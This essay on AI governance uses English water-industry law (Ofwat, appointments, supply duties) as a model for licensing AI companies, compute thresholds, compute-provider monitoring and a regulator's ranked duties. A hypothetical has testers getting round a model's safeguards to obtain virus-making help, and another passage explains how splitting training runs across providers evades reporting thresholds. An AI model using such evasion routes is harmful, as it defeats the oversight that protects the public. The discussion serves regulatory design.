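1. The would-be replacement applies. Within 14 days it must publish a notice and serve it on the existing company, the drinking-water inspector, the environmental regulator and the local authorities.
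2. If the minister or regulator proposes to go ahead, they must publish their reasons and allow at least 28 days for objections.
3. They must consider the objections. A minister must also consult the regulator.
4. They must take care that the terms for transferring property do not unfairly harm the old company's shareholders and creditors.

The UK Parliament's earlier text, from the Director General's time, required personal notice only to the existing company and the local authorities. Parliament added the inspectors and environmental regulators to the list in 2014.

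### Newcomers inside an existing area

A newcomer can take over a site within another company's area by one of three main routes. Under what Ofwat calls the unserved criterion, the existing company serves no premises on the site. Under the consent criterion, the existing company agrees to give up the site. Under the large user criterion, a customer there uses at least 50 megalitres of water a year (250 in Wales) and wants to change supplier. Fifty megalitres a year is about 137,000 litres a day, so this route is for factories rather than households. Parliament added the large user route in 1992, and ministers can lower but not raise its threshold by regulation.

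According to *Getting a new appointment*, the newcomer must satisfy Ofwat that it can finance and carry out the work, and it then has the same duties as any other water company. Ofwat aims to decide within 85 working days of receiving a complete application. For an unserved site, Ofwat must also take account of what the existing company has spent preparing to serve it.

The newcomer typically buys water in bulk from the existing company at the site boundary. It usually owns the "last mile" of pipes and, as Southern Water explains in its charging methodology, becomes the monopoly supplier there. Companies compete once for the right to serve the site, after which residents have no more choice of supplier than their neighbours. The UKRN, a network of UK regulators, counts 12 small undertakers of this general kind, alongside 11 large water and sewerage companies and five that supply only water.

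Retail licences came later. Under the *Water Act 2014*, the regulator may license a company to use an undertaker's supply system. A retail authorisation covers sales to businesses only, because the UK Parliament excluded household premises. Using that system to supply customers without authority is a criminal offence, and any agreement that involves doing so is unenforceable.

The business market opened in April 2017, but allowing more sellers has not been enough to make most small firms shop around. Loveday's *Switching awareness edges up but activity remains flat* reports that about 3% of business customers switched retailer in 2024–25, and only 52% knew that they could. CCW, the water consumer body, received 2,562 escalated complaints from business customers in 2025–26, 211% more than before the market opened.

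### From one appointee to many permission holders

Very little of this procedure applies to AI. A data centre in Norway can serve a user in Leeds and, a second later, one in Lisbon, so the provider has no service area for an appointment to describe. It also lays no pipes to its customers, so a second provider can reach the same household without digging up the street.

An AI "appointment" would not cover a geographic area, so it would give a company no exclusive rights. It would be a permission to operate, open to any company that meets the conditions, and its closest equivalent in the water statute is the retail licence. The drafter would first have to prohibit anyone from running a data centre above a certain size, or offering a certain kind of model, without permission. The statute's appointment sections contain no such prohibition to copy, but its rules on unauthorised use of the pipes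 do. The rule that makes an unauthorised supplier's contracts unenforceable is also worth borrowing, because a provider that cannot collect its fees has a reason to apply for permission.

The regulator's job would also change from comparing candidates to be an area's only water company to checking each applicant against published criteria. It should give reasons for any refusal. The minister's duty to keep every area covered would end, so the regulator could refuse every applicant if no model were safe enough, but the law would no longer guarantee that a service exists.

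Section 11 would need to be narrower for AI companies. A water company accepts almost any condition in return for customers who cannot leave, and it can recover the cost from them. An AI company has rivals, so if the regulator imposed a costly condition on one company but not another, it would be deciding which of them won customers. The regulator could avoid most of that problem by setting standard conditions for each class of provider and using individual conditions only for risks specific to one company.

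Even identical conditions burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose that holding a permission costs £20 million a year in security, audits and specialist staff. A company with revenue of £10 billion would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, and one with revenue of £100 million would spend 20%. The permission adds to every entrant's fixed cost, which is F in the natural-monopoly test. If it adds enough, the law will produce the concentrated market on which the water Act is premised, and legislators may then respond with price limits.

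Delay is also a problem. Ofwat's 85 working days amount to nearly four months, which is tolerable for a housing estate that will need water for a century. If each new AI model had to wait that long, the delay would be about as long as the average lead closed models have held over open-weight ones in 2026. Giving permission to the company as a whole, with a duty to report important new models, would avoid most of this delay.

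### The 2023 licensing proposal

Licensing has been part of the AI debate for several years. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discussed requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write it, but that does not mean their companies endorsed it.

A deployment licence would work like the approval of a new medicine, with the developer having to show that a model met safety standards before selling it. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that this would be enough, because someone could steal a model before its release, or the developer could use it internally without ever releasing it. A development licence would therefore require secure storage, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. As precedents, they cited the special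 certificates that the United States requires for experimental aircraft and its registration of people who handle the most dangerous biological agents.

They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities and might be excessive for the models of 2023. They also warned that regulation can strengthen established companies, and suggested subsidies to help smaller ones comply. A footnote leaves open whether a government would license the activity or the company carrying it out, a choice that has since become central.

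### Choosing a trigger

A statute needs a test that lets companies check whether it covers them before they break it. Water law relies on the appointment document and, for large users, a meter reading. For AI, there are at least five possible tests, and they do not cover the same companies.

**Computing power owned.** Data centres are large and use a great deal of electricity, so this is the easiest test to check. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report any cluster (a group of linked machines) capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, if it also had fast enough internal connections. However, the owner may not know what its customers are doing, and the customers may own no computing power themselves. Such a threshold also needs regular revision as chips improve.

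**Computing power used in training.** The same order used a threshold of 10^26 operations for a single model. A cluster too small to be reported could still train a model that reaches this threshold. If a training run uses 34% of a cluster's theoretical speed, as Heim and colleagues assume in an example, a cluster exactly at the reporting threshold would reach 10^26 operations in about 34 days. A cluster two fifths as fast would take 85 days, which is still practical.

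*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do, although it can be measured in advance and was a fair guide for years. The paper's main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which improved by reasoning at length before it answered. Some of the gain came from reinforcement learning and some from the computing power used for each answer, which a training-compute threshold does not count. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and almost certainly fell below the usual threshold.

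Counting the operations is also difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing power used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer restarts from an earlier copy. If a model kept learning after release, its training would have no obvious end. Lawyers could settle these points, but jurisdictions might settle them differently, and developers would have an incentive to stay just below the threshold.

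**Capability.** The law could require an appointment when there is evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a weapon. This is the only test of the five that measures the danger directly. But the developer gets that evidence late, during or after training, and experts disagree about which test results should cause alarm. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that this trigger would reward a company for not testing for dangerous abilities, because it would then never find that the law applies to it. It would be better to use capability to decide how strict an existing permission should be.

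**Spending or revenue.** Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate the company. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies with banks, where a failure of internal process can make a safe product dangerous overnight, and contrast them with drug makers, whose product stays the same after it leaves the factory. Regulating the company can also address risks that aren't tied to a particular model, such as a careless background check on an employee who later sabotages the safety systems.

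Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to a spending threshold. The first is that a developer might split its spending among several subsidiaries. But courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and with so few developers at the frontier, the split would be easy to spot. The second is that if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, the threshold will miss the companies that make them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this, and it is a real concern because following the frontier costs little.

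They also expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a technical one, which seems optimistic because Anthropic's compute bill has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a company spending $16 million would pass $1 billion in three years.

Revenue is easier to audit than research spending but is a weaker indicator of risk. A laboratory that sells nothing could train a very dangerous model, while a large retailer with a modest AI team would exceed almost any revenue threshold. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, imposes its fullest duties on developers that have both trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and earned more than $500 million in a year.

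The **number of users** comes closest to the idea of a public utility, since it measures how many people would suffer if the service failed or treated them badly. The European Union's Digital Services Act already puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. AI users are harder to count, because one business customer may build a model into an app that a million people use, and a single person may run hundreds of automated agents. User numbers are also nearly useless as a measure of catastrophic risk, since a single customer may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

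No single trigger suits every kind of company, so a drafter could use several. The amount of computing power owned is a sensible test for compute providers, research spending for developers (with training compute as a backstop), and user numbers for the consumer duties of model-access providers. A company that carried out all three activities would need all three permissions.

### What compute providers can see

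Someone also has to notice when a company crosses a threshold. Heim and colleagues would give much of this work to compute providers, in four roles.

As *securers*, providers would protect models and data from theft. Their existing measures are probably good enough against opportunists if the customer also takes precautions, but almost certainly inadequate against hackers working for a state. As *record keepers*, they would record who used how much computing power, so that investigators could trace a model after an accident. As *verifiers*, they would check customers' identities and whether customers are doing what they declared. As *enforcers*, they would refuse, slow or cut off a customer that broke the rules, for example one that could not prove it had notified the government of a large training run.

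All this depends on what a provider can observe without reading its customers' code or data. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and studied the privacy policies of large and small ones. They found that providers already have much of the useful information because they need it for billing and maintenance.

| Information | What it can show | Do providers have it? |
|---|---|---|
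| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Yes, though customers can fake much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | The most computing power the customer could have used | Yes, and it is very hard to falsify |
| Electricity use and traffic between machines | Whether the job looks like training or like answering users | Yes |
| Activity inside each chip | A closer estimate of the work done | Some do |
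| Code, training data and settings | What the model is and what went into it | No, by design |

Billing records alone are enough to estimate how much computation a customer can perform. The estimate is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the share of that speed a job normally achieves, and the rental time. A customer that rents 20,000 chips for 60 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 34% of that speed, can perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. That is roughly a third of the American threshold, so the provider does not have to report it.

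If the customer then moves the half-trained model to a second provider and later to a third, renting the same amount from each, the total passes 10^26 without any single provider detecting it. Bank customers do something similar when they split a large payment to avoid an automatic report. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers monitor how fast a customer uses computing power as well as the total, and share some information with one another in a form that protects privacy.

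Telling one kind of job from another is less certain. In one set of experiments, software identified which of ten types of AI model was running with 95% accuracy, from technical readings alone. Heim and colleagues caution that the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves under controlled conditions, and that a 5% error rate may be too high in practice. If a provider hosted 1,000 large jobs, ten of which were frontier training runs, a classifier that was wrong 5% of the time would flag about 59 jobs, and about 50 of those would be false alarms. Heim and colleagues would therefore also have customers declare what they are doing, and use the software to decide which declarations to investigate.

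A provider cannot currently tell which model a customer is running, whether the developer ran a safety test, or whether the training data included, say, viral genomes. Special hardware may eventually let a customer prove such facts without revealing anything else. Until then, the provider can enforce a rule against a customer far more easily than one against a model.

A company with these powers needs to be supervised itself, especially if it has ties to the developers it would be checking. Heim and colleagues therefore wanted spot checks on providers and perhaps a register of advanced chip sales, so that a government would know where the chips were. They also suggested making a provider's operating licence, or its access to the newest chips, depend on good conduct. This need for supervision is the strongest argument for including compute providers in an AI statute, and it applies whether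 or not they are natural monopolies.

The American rules they hoped to build on did not last. Besides requiring reports on large clusters, the executive order called for compute providers to identify foreign customers and report any that trained a model above the threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Department of Commerce had proposed detailed customer-identification rules a year earlier but had not finalised them. A presidential order was a weak foundation for a permanent licensing system, so a British government that wanted one would do better to put the main duties in an Act.

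### Five companies

The easiest way to see how the triggers differ is to apply them to real business arrangements. "Yes" means the trigger would bring the company under the statute.

| Company | Compute owned | Training compute | Capability | Research spending | Users in England |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company renting to a laboratory | Yes | No | No | Only if it also develops AI | No |
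| Laboratory with its own data centres | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it sells access |
| Reseller | No | No | Only if the rule covers sellers | No | Yes, if large |
| Publisher of open weights | Perhaps | Yes, if the run was large | Yes, if someone tests the model | Yes, if large | Nobody can count them |
| Foreign provider | Only for data centres in England | Only if the law reaches abroad | Only if the law reaches abroad | Only if the law reaches abroad | Yes |

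The cloud company owns the machines but trains nothing, so a statute triggered only by training would not cover it and could not use it to check on the laboratory. Both the cloud company and the laboratory should need a permission, and the cloud company should have to confirm that the laboratory holds one before renting it more than a set amount of computing power. Water law has a similar arrangement, in which a newcomer that buys bulk water from the surrounding company holds its own appointment and each company is responsible for its own part of the supply.

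A laboratory with its own data centres meets every test, so it is clearly covered, but it would be hard to supervise because no outside company keeps the records or can refuse to run the job. The regulator would need its own inspectors or independent auditors. The drafter must also decide whether to issue one permission or two. Under section 11, when one document appoints a company for both water and sewerage, every condition in it counts as a condition of both appointments. In an AI statute, that rule would make a breach of a model-safety condition a breach of the data-centre permission too. This would give the regulator a powerful threat, perhaps too powerful if other customers depended on the same data centres.

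A reseller buys computing power or model access in bulk and sells it in smaller amounts. It may own no chips and train no models, but it is the only company that knows the final customer. If the statute ignores resellers, a developer can buy through one without being identified, because the cloud company sees only one large, respectable account. The proposed American rules dealt with this by extending customer identification to the foreign resellers of American providers. An English statute could likewise require resellers to identify large customers and pass the details to the provider they buy from, without requiring small firms to hold a full permission.

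In the water model, a company that holds a retail licence cannot also be appointed as an undertaker. Applying this rule to AI would do harm because it would stop a cloud company from selling other developers' models on its own machines, which is an ordinary and useful service. If legislators fear that such a company will favour its own models, a rule against unfair treatment would be more proportionate.

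No choice of trigger can fully control the use of open-weight models. A large publisher may need a permission when it trains the model or spends the money, but it cannot recall copies after release, so any condition on safety testing has to apply before then. After release, the statute can still cover companies that host the model for many customers. Compute providers can detect large-scale use, but they cannot tell which model is being used, and someone running a copy on their own hardware would go undetected. Requiring a permission from every such user would be intrusive and very hard to enforce, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that strict limits on possession would work for long without close cooperation between governments.

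The foreign provider may have no office, staff or machines in England. Only the user trigger clearly connects it to the country, so the statute would have to cover anyone who offers a service to people in England, wherever the computers are. Enforcement would then depend on the provider's ties to Britain, such as a subsidiary, business customers who want enforceable contracts, or payments that pass through British banks. Foreign law may also forbid the provider to hand over what the English regulator asks for. To avoid such conflicts, Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report to the government of the allied country where its customer is based, and the two governments could exchange information.

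They also suggest that countries could restrict exports of advanced chips to places that refuse to supervise their compute providers. That is mainly an American option, because the United States and its partners control the manufacture of those chips. England's main leverage is access to its customers, which a provider can choose to give up. A water company has to stay until a successor takes over, but a foreign AI company could quickly close its English accounts, and some of its former customers would probably reconnect through a network abroad.

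## Setting up the regulator and its duties

The regulator that issues permissions to AI companies will also have to suspend those permissions, sometimes against the wishes of both a rich company and a minister. In water, the UK Parliament first gave the equivalent job to a single official, the Director General. Section 1 of the 1991 Act gave the Director General some protection from ministers, who could end the term early only for incapacity or misbehaviour, not for an unpopular decision on prices.

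The protection was incomplete because the minister chose whether to offer a Director General further terms of up to five years. Anyone who wanted to stay therefore had a reason to keep ministers happy as the first term ran out. A longer, non-renewable term would remove that incentive. In practice the office was stable, with only two holders between 1989 and 2006, Ian Byatt and Philip Fletcher.

### What the regulator had to put first

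A regulator's legal duties matter most when two worthwhile aims conflict. Sections 2 and 3 of the original Act set an order of priority, which bound the minister as well as the Director General:

1. Make sure that companies carry out their water and sewerage functions properly in every area and can finance the work, "in particular, by securing reasonable returns on their capital".
2. Subject to that, protect customers over charges and quality, promote efficiency, and help competition between companies that hold or want appointments.
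3. So far as the duties above allow, further the conservation of wildlife and natural beauty.

"Subject to" means that the regulator must put the higher duty first if it cannot satisfy both. If low bills would have left a company unable to pay for its works, the Director General had to allow higher bills. The Act left this judgement to the Director General, who had to act in the way that "he considers is best calculated" to meet the duties. Under wording like this, a court can overturn an unreasonable judgement but will not normally substitute its own.

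The Act ranked investors' returns above customers' interests because it treated finance as part of providing the service. Pipes last for decades, but investors have to pay for them at the start. They will accept a low return only if they expect the regulator to let them earn the money back, and customers cannot change supplier if the money runs out. The duty covers only a company's ability to fund its functions and does not guarantee every shareholder a profit.

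Parliament has since added aims and flattened the order. The amended section 2 has five main duties, all of the same rank.

| When | Change | What the regulator must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Consumer objective | Protect present and future consumers, by promoting competition where appropriate |
| 2005 | Ministerial guidance on social and environmental policy | Have regard to it |
| 2014 Act | Resilience objective | Secure long-term supply against environmental pressure, population growth and changing demand |
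| 2014 Act | Statement of ministers' strategic priorities, replacing the guidance | Act in accordance with it |
| 2024 | Growth duty, which already applied to many other regulators | Have regard to the desirability of economic growth |

The consumer objective comes first in the list of main duties, but the UK Parliament gave it no priority over the other four. These aims can conflict. Replacing old mains early, for example, helps future consumers and makes the supply more resilient, but today's consumers pay for it. The Act requires Ofwat to consider all of these aims and lets it decide how much weight to give each.

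The regulator's duty to "have regard to" ministers' guidance, which let it depart from that guidance for a good reason, became a duty to act "in accordance with" a ministerial statement, which leaves it much less room. Under the 2005 version, ministers had to lay draft guidance before Parliament for 40 days, and either House could block it. An AI statute could keep that safeguard and let ministers set general priorities, while barring them from directing a decision about a named company.

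### One official, a board or a merged regulator

In 2024 the government asked Sir Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to lead an Independent Water Commission. His final report, in July 2025, recommended merging the water regulators, and Defra accepted this in its white paper. Defra said that the four existing bodies had "overlapping and conflicting remits", and that Ofwat relied too heavily on comparing companies and modelling their costs. Those methods can miss problems specific to one company, such as unusually old pipes or risky debts.

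The merged regulator would give each company its own supervisory team, which would stay in regular contact with it and learn its engineering and finances. Riskier companies would get closer scrutiny. A published manual would keep the teams consistent, and the regulator's board would oversee them. Defra also proposes "constrained discretion", in which Parliament sets the outcomes and legal limits and the regulator chooses how to achieve those outcomes. Dedicated supervisory teams and constrained discretion are both familiar from banking supervision, where Cunliffe used to work.

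The Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee saw the appeal of joined-up regulation but doubted parts of the design. Cunliffe had wanted to deal with everything that affects water, including farming and roads, but a regulator built around water companies might neglect the rest. The committee also expected friction inside the new body and with the regulators that remain outside it. It was especially worried about capture, since a team that works with one company for years may come to share that company's view of what is reasonable. Its remedies included audits by Defra, independent analysis by regional water authorities, and a role for MPs in appointing the chair and chief executive.

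Merging regulators can also damage the parts that work. The committee found that drinking water was one of the few areas in fairly good order, and wanted the new regulator to preserve the best of the Drinking Water Inspectorate. The trade union Unison feared the loss of specialist jobs and weaker environmental protection, according to the Morning Star's *New water ‘super-regulator’ must retain specialist roles, Unison says*.

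| | One official | Board | Merged regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | One person can decide overnight | Slower, unless the board delegates emergencies | No waiting for another agency, but years to set up |
| Consistency | Policy may change with the official | Overlapping terms carry policy forward | One set of priorities, if its teams apply them alike |
| Accountability | Everyone knows who decided | Members share the blame | One body answers for everything, but it settles conflicts in private |
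| Exposure to pressure | One person to persuade or wear down | Several people to persuade | No separate regulator to object if industry wins it over |

Merging regulators can hide their disagreements from the public, a drawback that usually gets too little attention. When Ofwat wants lower bills and the Environment Agency wants cleaner rivers, outsiders can see the conflict and judge the compromise, but after a merger two directors may settle it in a private meeting.

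### Where the Water Bill stands

None of this is law yet. The government had promised a bill in 2026, including in the King's Speech in May. On 10 November the water minister told Parliament that the bill "will be introduced next year", meaning 2027 (Hardy, 2026, *Regional water councils*). On 2 December, with the government's Water Bill still unpublished, the Liberal Democrats planned to present a bill of their own, which would replace Ofwat with a "Clean Water Authority". This was a ten-minute rule bill, a procedure that publicises an idea but rarely leads to legislation.

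Ofwat therefore keeps its existing powers, and the amended section 2 still governs how it uses them. The government's plans have grown since January. Business Quarter's *Water Bill widens state ownership options* (2026) reports that the bill will also repeal old limits, all below 3%, on the government's shareholdings in the large water companies.

Ministers may want closer control of regulators too. In November the Cabinet Office announced that it would move powers from arm's-length bodies to government departments, citing democratic accountability. It did not say which powers the new water regulator might lose. The announcement is in tension with a white paper that offers investors stable, independent regulation, so a drafter should not assume that independence is a settled part of the British model.

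### Which form would suit AI

The merger of the water regulators is meant to fix a split in regulation that AI does not have. The CMA can already deal with ordinary abuses of market power, so AI has little need for a full economic regulator unless frontier training turns out to be a natural monopoly. A new AI regulator could concentrate on safety, security and continuity of service, and refer competition problems to the CMA.

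Supervisory teams make more sense for AI than for water. There are only a few frontier developers, they work differently, and their methods change within months, so a safety regulator would learn very little from comparing their average costs. A team that knew how one company trained, tested and deployed its models would be far more useful. METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic gives some idea of the work involved, although METR was there by agreement.

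The risk of capture would also be greater, because each supervisor would depend on one company's staff to explain systems that few outsiders understand. Rotating supervisors every two years would help, though some of their knowledge would be lost. A second team that had not dealt with the company could also review major decisions.

In an emergency, such as an AI agent breaking into other organisations' computers, one official should be able to suspend the service immediately, without waiting for a board meeting. Because that official could panic or give in to a minister, the suspension should lapse unless the board confirms it within, say, seven days. The board would make general rules and grant permissions in the ordinary way.

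The regulator would also need a chief safety inspector with the right to publish a dissent. If the board allowed a model that the inspector thought dangerous, Parliament and the public would find out. This would restore some of the public disagreement that is lost when regulators merge.

### Should the regulator keep AI companies solvent?

The duty to secure a company's finances transfers to AI worse than any other part of section 2. Water investors accept modest returns in exchange for low risk, while investors in AI developers hope for very large profits and know they may lose everything. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were more than twice its revenue, and investors still put money in. A regulator with a duty to secure reasonable returns would have to decide which of these investments to protect, and the public might bear the losses from bad ones through higher prices or weaker competition.

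The best argument for keeping some version of the duty is that a company short of money may cut its safety staff, neglect security or rush out a model. Hospitals and public services may also come to depend on one provider. But the regulator can address these problems with specific conditions, such as a protected budget for security and enough cash to close the service in an orderly way, without having to keep the owners in business.

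The duty could do harm when the regulator needs to stop a profitable model. Models no more than six months old bring in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue, or at least $13.6 billion a quarter. If one model brought in half of this, a 60-day worldwide suspension would put about $4.5 billion of sales at risk. The actual loss would be smaller because some customers would switch to the company's older models, but the company would still have a strong reason to fight the suspension.

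Under the 1991 wording, the company's lawyers could point out that Parliament had made the company's finances a primary duty and customer protection a secondary one. The regulator could reply that a dangerous service is not "properly carried out". That is reasonable, but a regulator acting in an emergency should not have to rely on it. The amended wording would help the company less, because finance is only one of five equal duties, but the answer would still be unclear.

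### A different order of duties

A drafter could replace section 2 with the following order, in which each duty is subject to those above it:

1. Prevent a serious and credible risk that an AI system will cause mass death or escape human control.
2. Protect people from other serious harm, including harm from the sudden loss of a service they depend on.
3. Protect present and future users from unfair treatment, by promoting competition where appropriate.
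4. Avoid unnecessary cost to providers, and have regard to innovation and economic growth.

The order contains no duty to secure returns. Its first duty is close to current government policy. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports Andy Burnham's call for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The first duty needs the words "serious and credible" because almost any capable model carries some remote risk of catastrophe, and without a threshold the duty would always override the other three.

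Suppose a company released its best model eight weeks ago. Forty hospitals use it to check prescriptions, and millions of people use it for ordinary work. Testers then find a way round the model's safeguards and get detailed help with making a dangerous virus. They cannot tell how much this would help someone with no laboratory training. The company needs six weeks to fix the fault and warns that suspending the model could bankrupt it.

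If the regulator judges the risk serious and credible, the draft order clearly requires it to suspend the general public's access immediately. Possible bankruptcy comes under the fourth duty and cannot outweigh the first. The decision is harder for hospitals because doctors may have come to rely on the model to catch dangerous doses, so switching it off overnight could kill patients. Those deaths come under the second duty, and a strict reading would require the regulator to accept them even if the hospitals' continued use added almost nothing to the risk of an attack.

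To fix this fault, the draft needs another rule requiring the regulator, where several measures would reduce the greater danger by about the same amount, to choose the one that does the least harm under the remaining duties. The regulator could then let the hospitals keep a restricted version that only checks prescriptions and is open only to identified staff. If the company could not separate that version from the dangerous one, the regulator would have to suspend both and help the hospitals return to manual checks.

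One objection is that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so someone may soon publish one with the same ability. The suspension would still delay access, perhaps long enough for laboratories that sell DNA to tighten their checks on orders, but the regulator should not treat the danger as over. The more serious objection is that an English regulator can stop the service only in England, while an attacker can use it from elsewhere. Unless the company withdraws the model worldwide or other governments act too, a national regulator can't fully perform the first duty on this list.

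### People, money and secrets

Even well-written duties are of little use if the regulator cannot understand the companies it oversees. Frontier developers can pay far more than the civil service, and they compete for the same small group of researchers. In *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* (2026), the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee recommended funding the new water regulator from permit fees and company levies so that it could offer competitive salaries. Ofwat already recovers its costs from water companies through their conditions of appointment.

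AI companies could easily fund the regulator. If it cost £100 million (about $130 million) a year and Anthropic alone paid for it, the bill would be about 0.2% of the company's annualised third-quarter revenue. Charging companies in proportion to revenue would also spare small ones the heavy burden of a flat fee.

Depending on a few companies for funding is riskier. If four companies split the bill equally and one left the country, the regulator would lose a quarter of its income, perhaps just after taking action against that company. Ofwat does not face this threat because a water company cannot move its pipes abroad. An AI regulator should set its budget before dividing the bill, and have a public reserve to replace the fees of any company that leaves. The companies should have no say in how the regulator spends the money.

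Higher pay does not solve the problem of people moving between the regulator and the industry. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the science committee to the AI minister, gives a recent example. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research. The committee chair called this a clear conflict of interest and asked whether it would be enough for Clifford to step out of particular decisions. ARIA is not a regulator, and the same arrangement would be much harder to defend in one.

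The water committee wants restrictions on recruitment between the regulator and the companies. A complete ban would be a mistake for AI, because people who have trained frontier models know where to look for problems. A better rule would bar new recruits from work on their former employer for two years, make them give up any shares in AI companies, and require senior staff to wait a year before joining a company they supervised. The regulator would probably have to pay them during that year. Some good candidates would still refuse, but losing them is acceptable for the few posts with the power to grant or suspend a permission.

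The regulator's staff would also see valuable secrets, including training methods, security weaknesses and unreleased test results. The water statute lets the regulator demand documents when it suspects a breach, and makes it a criminal offence to disclose information about a particular business without permission. An AI regulator would need the power to demand documents before it suspected a breach. It should inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises wherever possible, since a government office holding copies of several frontier models would be an obvious target for spies.

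Secrecy can also protect a regulator from criticism. Outsiders could not check the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. A statutory regulator could see such evidence and publish its conclusions, but outsiders would have to trust the regulator. A second body with access to the same evidence, such as a small panel of security-cleared scientists, could check those conclusions.

### The AI Security Institute is not yet a regulator

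Britain already has much of the expertise a regulator would need in its AI Security Institute, which the government set up in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release, and with attracting top technical staff on lower salaries than the private sector offers. Other countries' institutes use its testing software, Inspect. But the institute does not have a regulator's powers.

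| | Ofwat | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Separate public body, created by statute | Part of a government department |
| Access to information | Legal power to demand it | Depends on developers' cooperation |
| Power over companies | Can order compliance and impose fines | None |
| Funding | Fees from the companies | Government money |

The AI Security Institute can test an open-weight model without asking anyone. It reports on its website that recent open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. But it needs the developer's help to test an unreleased closed model. In September 2026 the White House asked American laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

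The AI Security Institute's place inside government also makes it less independent than Ofwat. *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (Cabinet Office, 2026) reports that the government gave Leung a second job as security adviser to its AI Taskforce. That is sensible for a research body that informs ministers. If the institute decided whether a company could operate, its leaders would need more distance from ministers.

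The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the present arrangements, including the lack of access to models, independent checks of safety claims, compulsory incident reporting and the power to stop a system. In October, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers had proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, giving the government broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. The clause would address the lack of access, but it would give the power to ministers rather than to an independent regulator.

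The government is much less keen on a dedicated AI law. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told a Commons committee that the government was still considering the "full range of potential interventions". By December, ministers wanted to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek common standards before legislating at home, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) gives the business secretary's reason, which is that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models.

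That risk is real, since the main developers are foreign and can withhold a model. But Britain lost early access for 17 days in September without having passed any such law. A statute could at least make testing a condition of selling to British customers, so that withholding a model would also mean giving up those sales. If the American government forbade the test, the developer would have to choose between losing the British market and disobeying its own government. Most would probably give up the British market, at least for a while, so a drafter should try to secure an agreement with Washington before the power comes into force.

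## Writing duties to supply and duties to refuse

A household in England can demand mains water, and its regional company has few grounds for refusing. The AI permissions described so far give customers no similar right, so a provider could hold a permission and sell to nobody, or to everyone except its rivals. A drafter could copy the supply duties in Part III of the Water Industry Act, but those duties rest on the assumption that one more customer will do no harm, which is not true of a frontier model.

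### What a water company must supply

In its 1991 text, the UK Parliament gave every undertaker a general duty to run an efficient system and make water available to people in its area who demand it. More detailed duties cover each stage of supplying a new house:

1. If there is no main nearby, the owner, the occupier or the council can require the company to lay one, normally within three months. For twelve years they may have to make up any gap between the main's income from water charges and the repayments on a loan to build it. If the repayments are £15,000 a year and the charges £9,000, they owe up to £6,000.
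2. The owner or occupier serves a notice asking for a connection. The company has 14 days to set conditions, such as a deposit, a meter or better plumbing. Once the customer has met them, it has 14 days to connect an existing pipe, or normally 21 days to lay a new one in the street.
3. When the occupier asks for water, the company must supply enough for domestic purposes, and must keep doing so if the occupier changes.

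A customer can sue for any loss that a breach causes, unless the company took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

Businesses have a weaker right to a water supply. A company can turn down a factory, or a data centre that wants cooling water, if the new supply would put its existing customers or likely future household demand at risk, or if protecting them would require unreasonable spending. The regulator settles disputes, and the company has to show why it should not supply. The regulator can also order one water company to sell water in bulk to another when the two cannot agree, on terms that take account of the seller's costs and a reasonable return.

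The 1991 text let a company cut off a home seven days after demanding payment of a bill, unless the occupier disputed the debt. The 1999 ban on disconnection for unpaid bills covers homes, hospitals, schools, care homes, prisons and the emergency services, according to the *Explanatory Notes Water Industry Act 1999* (1999). Parliament also banned companies from reducing the flow to these places to make customers pay. That second ban is worth copying because an AI provider can easily slow or weaken a customer's service without closing the account.

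Companies can still interrupt the supply for repairs, but if a home will be without water for more than 24 hours, they must provide an emergency supply nearby. A company that cuts someone off without a legal power to do so commits an offence.

### Undue preference

Section 2 requires the regulator to ensure that companies show "no undue preference" and "no undue discrimination" when they set their charges. The word "undue" allows different prices when there is a good reason. A factory that takes a large, steady supply may cost less to serve per litre than a row of shops. But if a company charged two similar factories different prices because it owned shares in one of them, the regulator should object.

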